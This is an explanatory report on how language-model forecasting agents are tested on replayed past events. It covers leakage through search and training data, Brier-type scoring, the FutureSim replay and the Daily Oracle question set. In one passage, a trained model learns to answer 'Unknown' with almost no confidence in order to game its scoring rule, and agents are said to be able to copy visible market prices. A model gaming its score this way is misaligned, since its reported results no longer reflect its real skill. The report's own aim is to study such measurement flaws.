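# Forecasting benchmarks in simulated time: how language-model agents are tested on replayed events, and what the scores show

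## Why test a forecaster on events that have already happened

In this report, a forecast is a probability for an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as a 70 percent chance that a central bank raises its rate in September. Statisticians fit models to past data when a long series is available. Otherwise, people use judgment, weighing news, background knowledge and the record of similar cases. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets have shown that trained forecasters and pooled crowds can do this well. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to get language models to do it too. Lately they have used agents, which are models running inside software that lets them search, read and calculate over many steps before they answer.

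Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. Many newer tests avoid the wait by using past events. The tester asks the agent to forecast from a past date, shows it only what was public then, and scores its probabilities against the known outcomes. Such a test is a replay benchmark; papers also call the method backtesting, pastcasting, hindcasting or retrodiction.

### What a forecasting question contains

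A usable question needs wording that allows a definite answer, a rule for deciding it, and a date. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about SpaceX's large rocket: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" The background text explains that a frozen valve had just stopped one launch attempt. Under the resolution rule, a launch counts only if the rocket leaves the pad intact and under its own power by the deadline. Forecasters could enter probabilities from April 17, when the question opened. It was due to close on April 30 but resolved early, as Yes, on April 20.

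The rule must name the source that decides the answer, and the choice of source can change what is being forecast. For a forecaster, the date that matters is when information became public. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question dated July 1, 2026, on whether the first official estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6 percent first published for the first quarter. The second quarter had already ended, but the answer was still open because the Office for National Statistics did not release its estimate until August 13.

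### Waiting for the outcome, or hiding it

The obvious way to test a forecaster is to collect its probabilities on open questions, wait for the outcomes, and score the forecasts. The outcomes of such a live test can't leak because they don't exist yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs one, calls it "guaranteed leak-proof", and *ForecastBench*, a large public leaderboard, uses only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasts are submitted. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat live testing as the gold standard, but explain that researchers often do without it because an evaluation can last months or years and developers want to compare new models right away.

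Besides being slow, a live test cannot be rerun. A model released in December cannot take the test its predecessor took in September, with the same questions and the same news available. Live tests run on wall-clock time, as *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts it, so scores from different periods rest on different questions, and a rise may reflect a better model or easier questions. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) points out that when agents gather their own evidence, a live score also mixes what an agent found with how well it reasoned, and no later run can hold the evidence fixed to separate the two.

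A replay avoids all of these problems. Researchers can score the agent as soon as it answers. They can give a model released next year the same test at the same simulated date, and they can change the search tool or the memory while keeping everything else the same. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, give this as their main reason for preferring replays to trading on live markets, where conditions change during the experiment and a reliable signal takes a long time to build up. Researchers can also use the stored outcomes as training feedback.

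Testing on past events requires the tester to hide what happened later from a system that may have read about it. If that information leaks into the replay, the score is biased, usually upward, and adding questions does not remove the bias. Live testing is slow and its scores are noisy, but adding questions reduces the noise. *FinForesight* (2026), a backtesting benchmark for financial forecasting, treats it as still unclear whether historical backtests reliably reflect live performance across financial tasks.

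The word "live" has a second meaning in this literature, which causes confusion. Some developers call a benchmark live because they keep replacing its questions, so that new models have not trained on the answers. This usage follows LiveBench, a general test of language models that does not involve forecasting. ForecastBench and FutureX are live in both senses, since their questions are still open and their question sets are updated regularly (daily for FutureX). FABench, the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, is entirely a replay, yet its developers plan to generate new question sets as models advance for a "live leaderboard". Replacing questions guards against memorized answers but does not stop a search engine from returning news from after the simulated date, so "live test" is best kept for questions still open when the forecast is made.

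### How a replay works

The designs differ a great deal in detail, but nearly all of them follow the same steps.

1. The tester chooses questions that have since resolved. They may come from a forecasting tournament or a prediction market, or the tester may write them from news reports and calendars.
2. The tester fixes the simulated date. FABench uses one date for all 287 of its questions; other benchmarks give each question its own date, or several.
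3. The tester restricts the evidence. If *t* is the simulated date, the agent may see only documents published up to *t*. Some testers enforce this with a frozen corpus of dated articles, others by screening pages from the web.
4. The agent does its research and returns a probability, or a set of probabilities where the question has several options. In some benchmarks it then moves to a later date and revises.
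5. The tester compares the probabilities with the recorded outcomes, which the agent has never seen, and averages over all questions.

The choice of forecast dates can itself give away the answer. Halawi and colleagues test each question at five dates, most of them soon after it opens. The *k*-th date comes (*L* − 1)^(*k*/5) days after opening, where *L* is the number of days between opening and the scheduled close. For the Starship question *L* is 13, which puts the dates about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days in. The launch came on day three, so only the first two can be used. Spacing all five dates between the opening and the actual launch would keep more data, but dates bunched near the start would signal a Yes, because a question of the form "will this happen by such a date" can resolve early only if the event happens.

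Hindsight selection occurs when the choice or wording of questions gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which a tester puts to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows the test date can therefore deduce the answer from the question's inclusion in the test. No restriction on the evidence the model sees can prevent this, because the clue is in the question set.

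Search is the most obvious way for later information to reach the forecaster. This retrieval leakage occurs when a page with an old date contains newer text or a sidebar of current headlines. It can also occur when everything on the pages is old, because the search engine ranks them using later data. For example, a search for "January 6th" limited to 2020 returns pages about American politics, a connection few people would have made before the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

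Restricting the documents a model can consult does not stop answers from leaking through its training data. A model trained on text written after an event may already know what happened, and according to *FinForesight*, instructions to disregard such knowledge may not work. The usual defense is to ask questions that resolve some time after the model's knowledge cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) keeps only those that resolve at least 30 days after the documented date. How long the gap should be depends on how much one trusts that date. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues warn against treating them as guarantees that the model knows nothing later.

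### Scoring a probability

Most of these benchmarks use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared error, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an agent answers three questions with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and only the first event happens, its errors are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. Their squares are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.163. An agent that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

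Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. If an event has true probability *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected score works out to

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term is the event's own uncertainty, which nobody can reduce. The first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has 0.25, and a report of 1 has 0.30. Because only the honest report minimizes the expected score, statisticians call the score strictly proper. The unsquared error is not strictly proper, because its expected value is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for an exaggerated report of 1. Brier (1950) addressed this in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, writing that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with nothing but zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself".

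Published scores come on different scales, and it is easy to misread them. Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome, "no rain" as well as "rain", and so runs from 0 to 2. Benchmarks with multiple-choice questions still use it. For yes-or-no questions most papers count one side only, which halves the number. There is also the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as 100(1 − √Brier), using the average binary score, so that higher is better. The three forecasts from the example above look like this on each:

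| Scale | Range | The three forecasts | A forecaster with no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Brier score | 0 to 1, lower is better | 0.163 | 0.25 |
| Multi-option Brier score | 0 to 2, lower is better | 0.327 | 1 − 1/*K* for *K* options: 0.5 for two, 0.75 for four |
| Brier Index | 0 to 100, higher is better | 59.6 | 50 |

The best agent in Ye and colleagues' tests scored 0.546. On the binary scale that would be a disaster, worse than never having an opinion. On theirs, where most questions have several options and an even spread of probability scores 0.771, it is a respectable result. The top score on FABench, 58.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, corresponds to a binary Brier score of about 0.173. It does not mean that the model got 58 percent of questions right. A forecaster who said 51 percent for everything that happened and 49 percent for everything that did not would be on the right side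 every time and have an Index of 51. (FutureSim has yet another variant, on which declining to forecast scores 0.)

The Index is not strictly proper, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction after readers spotted the flaw. On a single question it amounts to the unsquared error, which gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. In their simulation, that incentive has almost gone by ten independent questions. The Index also ranks models exactly as the Brier score does, because they take the square root only after averaging. I see little reason to worry about the flaw on a benchmark of several hundred questions.

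Converting all scores to one scale still does not make two benchmarks comparable. A forecaster who knows only that a type of event happens 5 percent of the time will score 0.0475 on such events, while one who knows only the odds of a coin toss will score 0.25. A benchmark with many unlikely events therefore makes forecasters look better. Paleka and colleagues add that the score also undervalues skill on rare events. If half the events are coin tosses and half have a 5 percent chance, predicting the rare half perfectly lowers the average to 0.125, but improving the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 lowers it further, to about 0.1.

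### Calibration and the market price

When a well-calibrated forecaster gives questions a 70 percent chance of Yes, about 70 percent of them resolve Yes. To measure calibration, Wang and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bins by probability and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of Yes outcomes. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. People who must weigh the chance of an event against its consequences need calibrated probabilities.

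Calibration alone is a poor guide to skill, though. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a question about each one's chance of becoming Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help us tell which are more likely to win. Another gives 10 percent to each of five favorites, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5 percent to the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favorites won rather than one in ten, but is clearly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, but the difference is tiny (0.0085 against 0.0099).

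A raw score depends heavily on the questions, so testers often compare it with the score of a human forecast. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. A contract that pays a dollar and sells for 62 cents implies a probability of about 62 percent, so the market price at the simulated date is a human forecast of the same question, made at the same moment. The score of the human forecasts also indicates how hard the questions are. Opening market prices scored 0.215 in Tao and colleagues' set, not far below the 0.25 of a constant guess, while pooled human forecasts scored 0.149 in Halawi and colleagues' set. A model scoring 0.20 would beat the human forecasts in the first set but not in the second.

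An agent can forecast less accurately than the market without having reasoned badly, because traders may know things that no article in the corpus contains. The agent also must not see the market price. If the price appears in its search results, the agent can copy it, and matching the market is then no evidence that it forecasts as well as people do.

### From reading articles to searching for them

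The first of these tests for language models were closer to reading comprehension. For *ForecastQA*, Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write 10,392 questions from news articles and let models read only what had appeared before each question's date. The best model got 60.1 percent right, about 19 points below people. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, found many of those questions nonsensical (one asks how many people "the Representative of an internet" will speak to) and built Autocast from 6,707 tournament questions and a news archive ordered by date. On its yes-or-no questions, the best model reached 65 percent, against 92 percent for the human crowd. The gap had narrowed by 2024, when Halawi and colleagues had a language model write search queries, rank and summarize the results, and then forecast. On 914 test questions,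 their system scored 0.179 to the crowd's 0.149. The researchers had set the order of those steps in advance, whereas the agents of 2026 decide for themselves what to look up and when to stop. In Goel and colleagues' replay, a single run involves from 500 to more than 4,000 tool calls. If the search tool can return present-day material, each call that fetches a document could reveal the answer.

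## FutureSim: three months of news replayed day by day

Goel and colleagues released FutureSim in May 2026 to measure how well an agent updates its forecasts as news comes in, which a single forecast per question cannot show. The agent maintains 330 forecasts over three simulated months and decides each day which to revise. It cannot reach the web, so its tool calls cannot return present-day pages. Instead, it reads from a store of old news articles that grows by one day's news at a time.

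### A day in the simulation

The simulation starts on December 24, 2025. Each of the 330 questions is open from that day until it resolves, on one of 84 dates between January 1 and March 28, 2026. One question is who will become Nepal's new prime minister. The agent has to come up with up to five possible answers without a list of candidates and give each a probability. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, which leaves some for answers the agent has not thought of.

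Every simulated day then goes the same way.

1. The environment adds the day's articles to a folder the agent can read. It also refreshes a table of all the questions, with the agent's current forecasts and the outcomes known so far.
2. The agent does its research. It can query a search tool, read through the folder with terminal commands, write scripts and keep notes.
3. It submits or revises forecasts, one question at a time, and leaves the rest as they stand.
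4. It moves the clock to the next day. For each question that has just resolved, it learns the right answer and its own score.

Only two of these actions, submitting a forecast and moving to the next day, are part of the environment. Everything else depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Anyone can swap in a different harness as long as it respects the date limit. The main runs did not limit how much an agent could do in a day.

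The articles come from Common Crawl News, a public archive that stores news pages as they were when its crawler captured them, so the agent cannot see publishers' later edits. FutureSim's copy holds 7.36 million articles from 141 sources. Most predate the simulation, and about 244,000 are added while it runs, more than 2,500 a day. The search tool combines keywords with an embedding model, which represents passages as lists of numbers to find those with similar meanings. The model finished training in mid-2025, so its rankings cannot reflect what became important in 2026, whereas a present-day search engine's rankings for "January 6th" reflect the importance that date later gained.

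The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated process that can access only the files it needs. The sandbox blocks all network traffic except the link to the model's provider. It contains no folders for future dates, and the search tool rejects any end date later than the simulated date.

Goel and colleagues built this after trying the date filter of Brave, a commercial search engine. On the simulated date of January 30, 2026, an agent searched for favorites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics and limited the results to pages from that day or earlier. Brave returned a fan-wiki page dated January 9 whose preview text listed the medalists of the February race, and one of the 330 questions asked which country would take silver.

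### Where the questions come from

The questions come from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles published in the first quarter of 2026. The method refines earlier work by several of the same people. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues turned news reports into 52,000 questions to train a forecasting model. A language model reads a dated article and writes a question that the article answers, worded as if nobody knew the answer yet. Because questions written from later news can carry hints, they go through further passes to find text that gives the answer away.

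A question can also come too late, after public evidence has already settled the answer. One candidate question was which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles on April 13, 2026. The organization had named Mexico in January. GPT-5.5 searched the web and judged that the answer had first become clear on November 11, 2025, because Canada had just lost its measles-free status and only the United States and Mexico were approaching the same limit. The researchers discarded the question. They used the same check to move other questions' resolution dates back to the first day that public evidence settled the answer.

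FutureSim excludes questions that a model could answer confidently with search results from before June 2025, because they were too easy. It also excludes questions that models still got wrong in April 2026 with the whole web available, because the recorded answer might be faulty. About 3 percent of the original pool remained.

Low accuracy on the remaining questions is partly a result of this screening. A forecaster who follows the news would find many everyday events fairly predictable, and the June 2025 filter removes a good part of those. The other filter slightly offsets this effect because it discards some questions that are correctly labeled but hard.

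### The scoring rule

For a question with true answer *y*, the score is

1 − Σ (*p*(*o*) − 1[*o* = *y*])²,

where *p*(*o*) is the probability the agent gave to outcome *o*, and 1[*o* = *y*] is 1 for the true answer and 0 for any other. The sum runs over every outcome the agent named, plus the true one if the agent left it out. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose an agent gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.3. If A happens, the errors are 0.4 and 0.3, and the score is 1 − 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.75. If B happens, the errors are 0.6 and 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.36 − 0.49 = 0.15. If neither happens, the agent gave the true answer no probability, which adds an error of 1, so the score is 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 1 = −0.45.

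An agent that makes no forecast is left with only that last error, and 1 − 1 = 0. Abstaining therefore always scores 0.

Rearranging the sum makes it easier to see what a score above or below zero means. Each named outcome adds 2*p* − *p*² if it turns out to be true and subtracts *p*² if it does not. Now take all the outcomes to which an agent gave probability *p*, and suppose a share *f* of them come true. Their average contribution is

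2*pf* − *p*² = *p*(2*f* − *p*).

A calibrated forecaster is right as often as it predicts, so *f* equals *p* and the contribution is *p*², which is never negative. A forecaster that knows very little, and whose probabilities reflect that, can expect to finish at or slightly above zero. The contribution is negative only when *f* is less than half of *p*. For example, an agent that gives its answers a 40 percent probability would do better to say nothing only if it is right less than 20 percent of the time. Bad luck could push a calibrated agent below zero on a handful of questions, but over hundreds of questions, a clearly negative average means the agent was badly overconfident.

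FutureSim calls this quantity the Brier skill score, but that term usually means the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of a reference forecast, typically the long-run frequency of the event. A score of zero then means doing no better than always predicting that frequency. In FutureSim, the reference is making no forecast, which is easier to beat, so a positive FutureSim score is a smaller achievement than a positive skill score for a weather forecast.

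The rule gives little reward for honest guesses at hard questions. An agent that gives one answer a well-founded probability of 10 percent can expect a score of 0.01, hardly more than for abstaining. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on a one-answer version of the score, it learned to reply "Unknown" with almost no confidence to 40 percent of questions, so they had to reward accuracy as well. FutureSim counts such placeholders as wrong answers, and Goel and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of questions on which the answer the agent rated most probable was right.

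A forecast is also scored on every day the agent holds it. Agents are instructed to maximize this time-weighted total, so a correct forecast adds more to the total if it is made early than if it is made on the last day. The accuracies below are based on each agent's last forecast for each question. Agents could revise their forecasts until the day before the question resolved.

### Results from May 2026

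The researchers ran five models, each in a coding agent that its users might choose: GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, Qwen3.6 Plus in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. They repeated each run three times, because an agent can take a different path through the same news. As of May 15, 2026, their project page had no results for later models and no second set of questions. GPT-5.5 came before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which leads FABench.

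GPT-5.5 did best on both measures, with an accuracy of about 25 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 started behind it but improved considerably over the three months. The other three, which the researchers group as open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), scored below zero, which is worse than if they had submitted nothing. In the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Goel and colleagues describe such agents as worse calibrated than a constant predictor. Qwen3.6 Plus got worse during the simulation because it kept raising its confidence in its existing forecasts.

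The low accuracy of 25 percent partly reflects the questions, which offer no options to choose from and were filtered for difficulty. In the researchers' own harness, 101 of the 330 questions were answered correctly by at least one of the four best models, and 33 by all four. None of the four answered the other 229 correctly, though some of those may have been close to unpredictable. There is no human score for the full set, so it is unknown whether good forecasters would have reached 30 percent or 60. On live questions from the summer of 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots.

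Goel and colleagues wrote their own harness and found that it improved results across agents. It shows the agent how much of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is left. It clears that window every day and requires the agent to write down what it has learned before the simulated date advances. The agent keeps notes on single questions separate from general lessons, such as that it tends to be overconfident. The prompt also suggests a routine of checking which questions are about to resolve, searching, forecasting and then saving notes. Without such prompting, the open-weight models in early runs often just skipped from one day to the next.

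Agents that took more actions tended to score higher. GPT-5.5 took the most actions and Qwen3.6 Plus the fewest. But Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro took about the same number, and Claude scored far higher. The cost of long runs limits how often anyone repeats them. A run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $50 and one with Qwen3.6 Plus about $150. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Claude on monthly subscriptions and estimate that paying per call might have cost ten times as much.

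### How much of the news the agent uses

Three versions of the GPT-5.5 run, all at its highest reasoning setting, show what the daily news is worth.

| What GPT-5.5 had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No articles after the first day | 17.9% |
| New articles each day, forecasts revised in sequence | 24.8% |
| Each question asked separately, the day before it resolved | 31.2% |

The difference between the top two rows is the clearest evidence that FutureSim measures updating. Both runs used the same model, questions and number of days, but the run with fresh news got about 23 more answers right. Without fresh news, GPT-5.5 kept revising its forecasts and grew more confident each time, until its Brier skill score was negative.

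Measured by accuracy alone, the sequential agent achieved about half of the improvement that three months of news made possible. Goel and colleagues interpret its gap from the bottom row as a clear inefficiency in how the agent adapts. Just before each question resolved, an agent that updated perfectly would have the same forecast that it would make from scratch with the same articles.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the agent in the separate test had no earlier forecast to hold it back, but it also had only one question to think about, while the sequential agent had to divide its attention among hundreds. Some of the difference may therefore come from effort per question. Giving each question its own session every day could separate the two effects, but would cost much more. Second, the advantage nearly disappears on the Brier skill score, which rewards honest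 probabilities. When asked each question separately, GPT-5.5 put the right answer first more often, but spread its probabilities badly enough to cancel most of the benefit. On this score, there is only weak evidence that sequential updating made the forecasts much worse.

How the agent searches matters at least as much as when it searches. In another test, also run a day before the question resolved, GPT-5.5 received only the articles returned by one search on the question's title. Its score was strongly negative, and its accuracy was half what it achieved when it ran its own searches. A useful article often does not mention the event being forecast, so the agent has to read some articles first to learn what to search for next.

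### Starting everyone from the same bad forecasts

Claude Opus 4.6 improved more than GPT-5.5 over the three months, but it also had more room to improve. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) shows that such comparisons can easily mislead. Jenkins and Cardei gave seven models 40 resolved questions from the prediction market Manifold at four levels of evidence, from none to a full briefing, and fitted a straight line to the probability each model gave to the correct outcome at each level. The steeper the line, the more the model seemed to learn from evidence.

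If a model initially gives the correct answer a probability *a* and never lowers it, that slope cannot exceed 0.4(1 − *a*). A model that starts at 0.5 can gain up to 0.2 per level, while one that starts at 0.9 can gain at most 0.04, however well it reasons. A ranking by raw improvement can therefore favor models with worse starting forecasts, and improvement alone doesn't show whether a model learned well or started badly. In two of the three question sets that Jenkins and Cardei tried, models with worse starting forecasts improved faster, but in the third they improved more slowly.

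Goel and colleagues handle this by giving all five models in the improved harness the same opening forecasts, taken from Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest agent. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 by less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly at all. So at least part of GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek in the main runs came from better opening forecasts, not from faster learning afterwards.

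None of the five agents brought its score back up to zero by the end of March, even though the environment kept showing them negative scores as questions resolved. The stronger agents score above zero in the same harness when they start from their own forecasts. The researchers conclude that agents stay anchored to a bad starting point.

The agents' own instructions may explain some of this. The prompt for the improved harness includes the rule "Do NOT re-predict questions from scratch unless you find specific new evidence" and advice to skip questions on which there is no news. These instructions suit an agent with sound opening forecasts, because they discourage pointless changes. But an agent that inherits poor forecasts and follows the rule will leave many of them unchanged, so some of what looks like anchoring would be the agent following instructions.

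A further analysis fits this reading. There were only 46 questions, out of 330, on which all five agents revised their forecasts at least once. On those 46, the agents ranked the same as on the full set, and their scores rose very fast. When agents revised their forecasts, they seem to have done it well enough. The researchers reasonably suggest that these questions also had the strongest new evidence, so the results on them don't establish what would have happened on the others. Running the experiment again without the rule would be an easy way to find out.

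FutureSim does avoid another problem that Jenkins and Cardei found. When a language model that knew the outcome wrote their evidence briefings, the average probability on the true side rose from 0.52 to 0.69. When the writer did not know the outcome, it rose only to 0.57. The informed writer was told not to reveal the answer, and a check found explicit giveaways in under 2 percent of cases, so giveaways cannot explain most of the effect. The informed writer may have selected facts that supported the true outcome and stated them more strongly, or the uninformed writer may have had weaker material. In FutureSim, nobody compiles the evidence, and the agent gets whatever the archive's sources published that day, including stories that turned out not to matter.

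Their study also supports using a fixed set of questions. On the Manifold set, differences between questions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in final Brier scores, and differences between models for half a percent. When agents answer the same 330 questions, differences in difficulty largely cancel out in comparisons between them but still affect each agent's measured accuracy. At 25 percent accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 2.4 percentage points.

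### Memory, reasoning effort and company

When Goel and colleagues stopped three models from writing notes, all three did worse. In the transcripts, agents used their notes to record what they had found, why they had settled on a probability, and their mistakes on resolved questions. Notes also made agents less likely to be swayed by weak evidence. When a search turned up only stale articles, an agent with notes often kept its earlier estimate, while one without them would reason from scratch and accept a plausible story it had constructed.

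Reasoning effort also had a large effect on GPT-5.5. Accuracy rose up to the "high" setting, and "xhigh" brought no further gain. With reasoning switched off, accuracy was somewhat lower, but the Brier skill score collapsed. The model could still often name a likely answer but was far too confident in it. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, models spent a lot of it deciding what probability to give.

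In a small experiment, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 forecast the same questions at once, and each could see the average of all three forecasts from the day before. To encourage independent views, the researchers scored each copy by how far it beat the others, and told the copies so. The forecasts still converged, whereas they diverged when the copies ran separately.

Moving toward the group's forecast is a fairly good strategy under the scoring rule. Suppose one copy gives an answer 0.8 and another 0.4. If the answer is right, they score 0.96 and 0.64, an average of 0.80, but a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.84. If it is wrong, they average −0.40, and the 0.6 forecast scores −0.36. The average forecast never scores below the average of the individual scores, so a copy that moves toward the group can safely stay level with its rivals or slightly ahead. But the group loses variety, which is the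 reason for pooling forecasts. Overall, the copies performed about as well as in separate runs.

### Against the prediction market

Some of the questions overlap with Polymarket markets in which people had traded millions of dollars, and these markets provide the only human comparison in FutureSim. On the question of who would become Nepal's prime minister, GPT-5.5 at one point gave 34 percent to Balendra Shah, 18 percent to Khagendra Sunar and smaller amounts to three others. Shah became prime minister, so that forecast scores 0.51. Over the weeks, the model's probabilities moved much as the market's did, but a little later and less smoothly. Goel and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of social media posts in the archive.

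GPT-5.5 was sometimes ahead of the crowd on the Super Bowl winner, a market with $700 million in trades, but did much worse than the crowd on a Grammy award and a district election in Britain. FutureSim reports no average over all the questions that have a market. The curves make it plausible that the agent responded sensibly to real events, but they can't show whether it forecasts as well as the market, because a forecaster much better or much worse than the crowd could also produce a few striking cases in either direction.

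### What the design leaves out

Nothing the agent does in the simulation changes the next day's news, so FutureSim can replay recorded articles instead of modelling the world. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out tasks in which a forecast affects its own outcome, or in which the agent acts as well as predicts. For example, a company that wants an agent to set prices would need a model of how customers respond, which no archive contains.

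Because answers are free-form, another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, judges whether each forecast matches the recorded answer, making more than 10,000 comparisons a run. A more specific answer counts as a match ("David Raya" for "Raya"), but a vaguer one ("a goalkeeper") does not. In their earlier project, Chandak and colleagues used a small model as the judge, checked its judgments by hand and found at least 95 percent correct. FutureSim uses a different judge, whose error rate could be higher or lower. The same judge scores all agents, so its mistakes should affect their ranking less than their measured accuracy. If it wrongly accepted 3 percent of wrong answers, a true accuracy of 25 percent would be measured as about 27 percent.

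All 330 questions come from Al Jazeera's reporting. The outlet's coverage is broad, but just over half of the questions concern diplomacy or war, and another 23 percent are about sports. Business, technology, health and science share a category of 26 questions with several other subjects. If an agent were good at predicting ceasefires but poor at predicting interest rates, its FutureSim score would barely reflect that weakness.

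The researchers call their results a lower bound on what these models can do, since more sources, better tools or a better harness would raise the scores. This is fair as long as no answers have leaked, and the closed archive makes leaks through search unlikely. Every question also resolves after the knowledge cutoffs of the five models tested in May 2026. But text from that spring may contain answers, such as who governs Nepal, so testing models trained on it fairly will require new questions from a later quarter.

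## Questions written after the event: Daily Oracle and the audit of 2025

All of FutureSim's questions were written from news articles that already contained the answers. Writing questions this way is easy, and new articles appear every day. But the writer knows what happened, which can influence which questions get written and how they are worded. Daily Oracle, an earlier benchmark, shows how much this can matter. Paleka and colleagues made its questions a main target of their audit of forecasting tests, which they released in June 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

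### How Daily Oracle makes a question

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) aimed to build a test that would never go out of date. Their software picks six articles a day from outlets such as CNN and NPR, three at random and three from the day's biggest stories. Language models then carry out the remaining steps of turning the articles into questions.

1. One model summarizes the article, keeping only what was new on the day it appeared, so that the publication date can serve as the resolution date.
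2. A stronger model writes two true-or-false questions, the first with the answer Yes and the second with the answer No, and two multiple-choice questions.
3. The same model invents three wrong options for each multiple-choice question.
4. A cheaper model marks every question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, such as public interest and a clear time frame. Questions with at least 13 of the 14 points stay in.

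Daily Oracle has 31,510 questions for the years 2020 to 2024, about 17 a day. One asks which player will go on the New York Mets' injured list before a game on May 29, 2024. Another asks how many U.S. states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse will cross. Astronomers could have answered that decades earlier, so it should have failed the criterion that nobody can know the answer before the article appears. People also find this criterion hard to apply. When four people marked 60 questions on it, their agreement was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement), although this statistic also tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same mark.

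### What it showed about aging models

Dai and colleagues studied how a model's answers get worse as its training data ages. They first tested eight models with no access to news. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 percent on true-or-false questions and from 58.3 to 51.7 percent on multiple choice. A newer model wrote the questions from October 2024 on, so the last three months are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. However, the yearly averages were falling well before then.

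Much of this curve has little to do with forecasting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024, so its 81 percent on the true-or-false questions of 2020 mostly reflects memory. Only questions from after the cutoff call for a prediction. If predicting is harder than remembering, accuracy should fall faster after that date. GPT-4's did on multiple-choice questions, by 18.5 percent a year after its cutoff against 4.2 percent before. On true-or-false questions, though, it fell faster before the cutoff. Five models had a stated cutoff, and each took both kinds of question. The trend was worse after the cutoff in six of those ten cases, so the evidence for a sharp break is much weaker than the evidence for a slow decline. (The cutoffs are not exact either.)

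The decline continued when the models could read five articles from before the resolution date, even where the articles raised their accuracy. It also continued in most models when they were given the source article and only needed to find the answer in it. Dai and colleagues conclude that an old model lacks recent facts and also has an outdated broader understanding of the world, which search alone does not fix.

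### When only one answer could have arrived

The first flaw the audit describes, which Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage, can affect any replay, whoever wrote the questions. Their example is the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. Questions with distant deadlines leak in the same way. Halawi and colleagues used only questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and one of them asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could not have resolved as No until 2036, so its inclusion meant the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the set had resolved early like this. Halawi and colleagues had chosen forecast dates that would not reveal an early Yes, but using only resolved questions still revealed it. In PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, at least 10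 percent were trivial for anyone who knew that date.

This kind of leak also worsens the scores of honest forecasts. Suppose a good forecaster gives each of these events a 30 percent chance, which is right for the full period up to the deadline. Because every such event in the test happened, the forecaster scores 0.49 on them, while one that deduces the answer scores 0. If such questions make up 3.8 percent of the test, deducing the answers improves the average score by about 0.019. For comparison, Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the human crowd by 0.030. Nobody has shown that their system reasoned this way, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that any flaw they found inflated a published result.

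### What the news reports and what it leaves out

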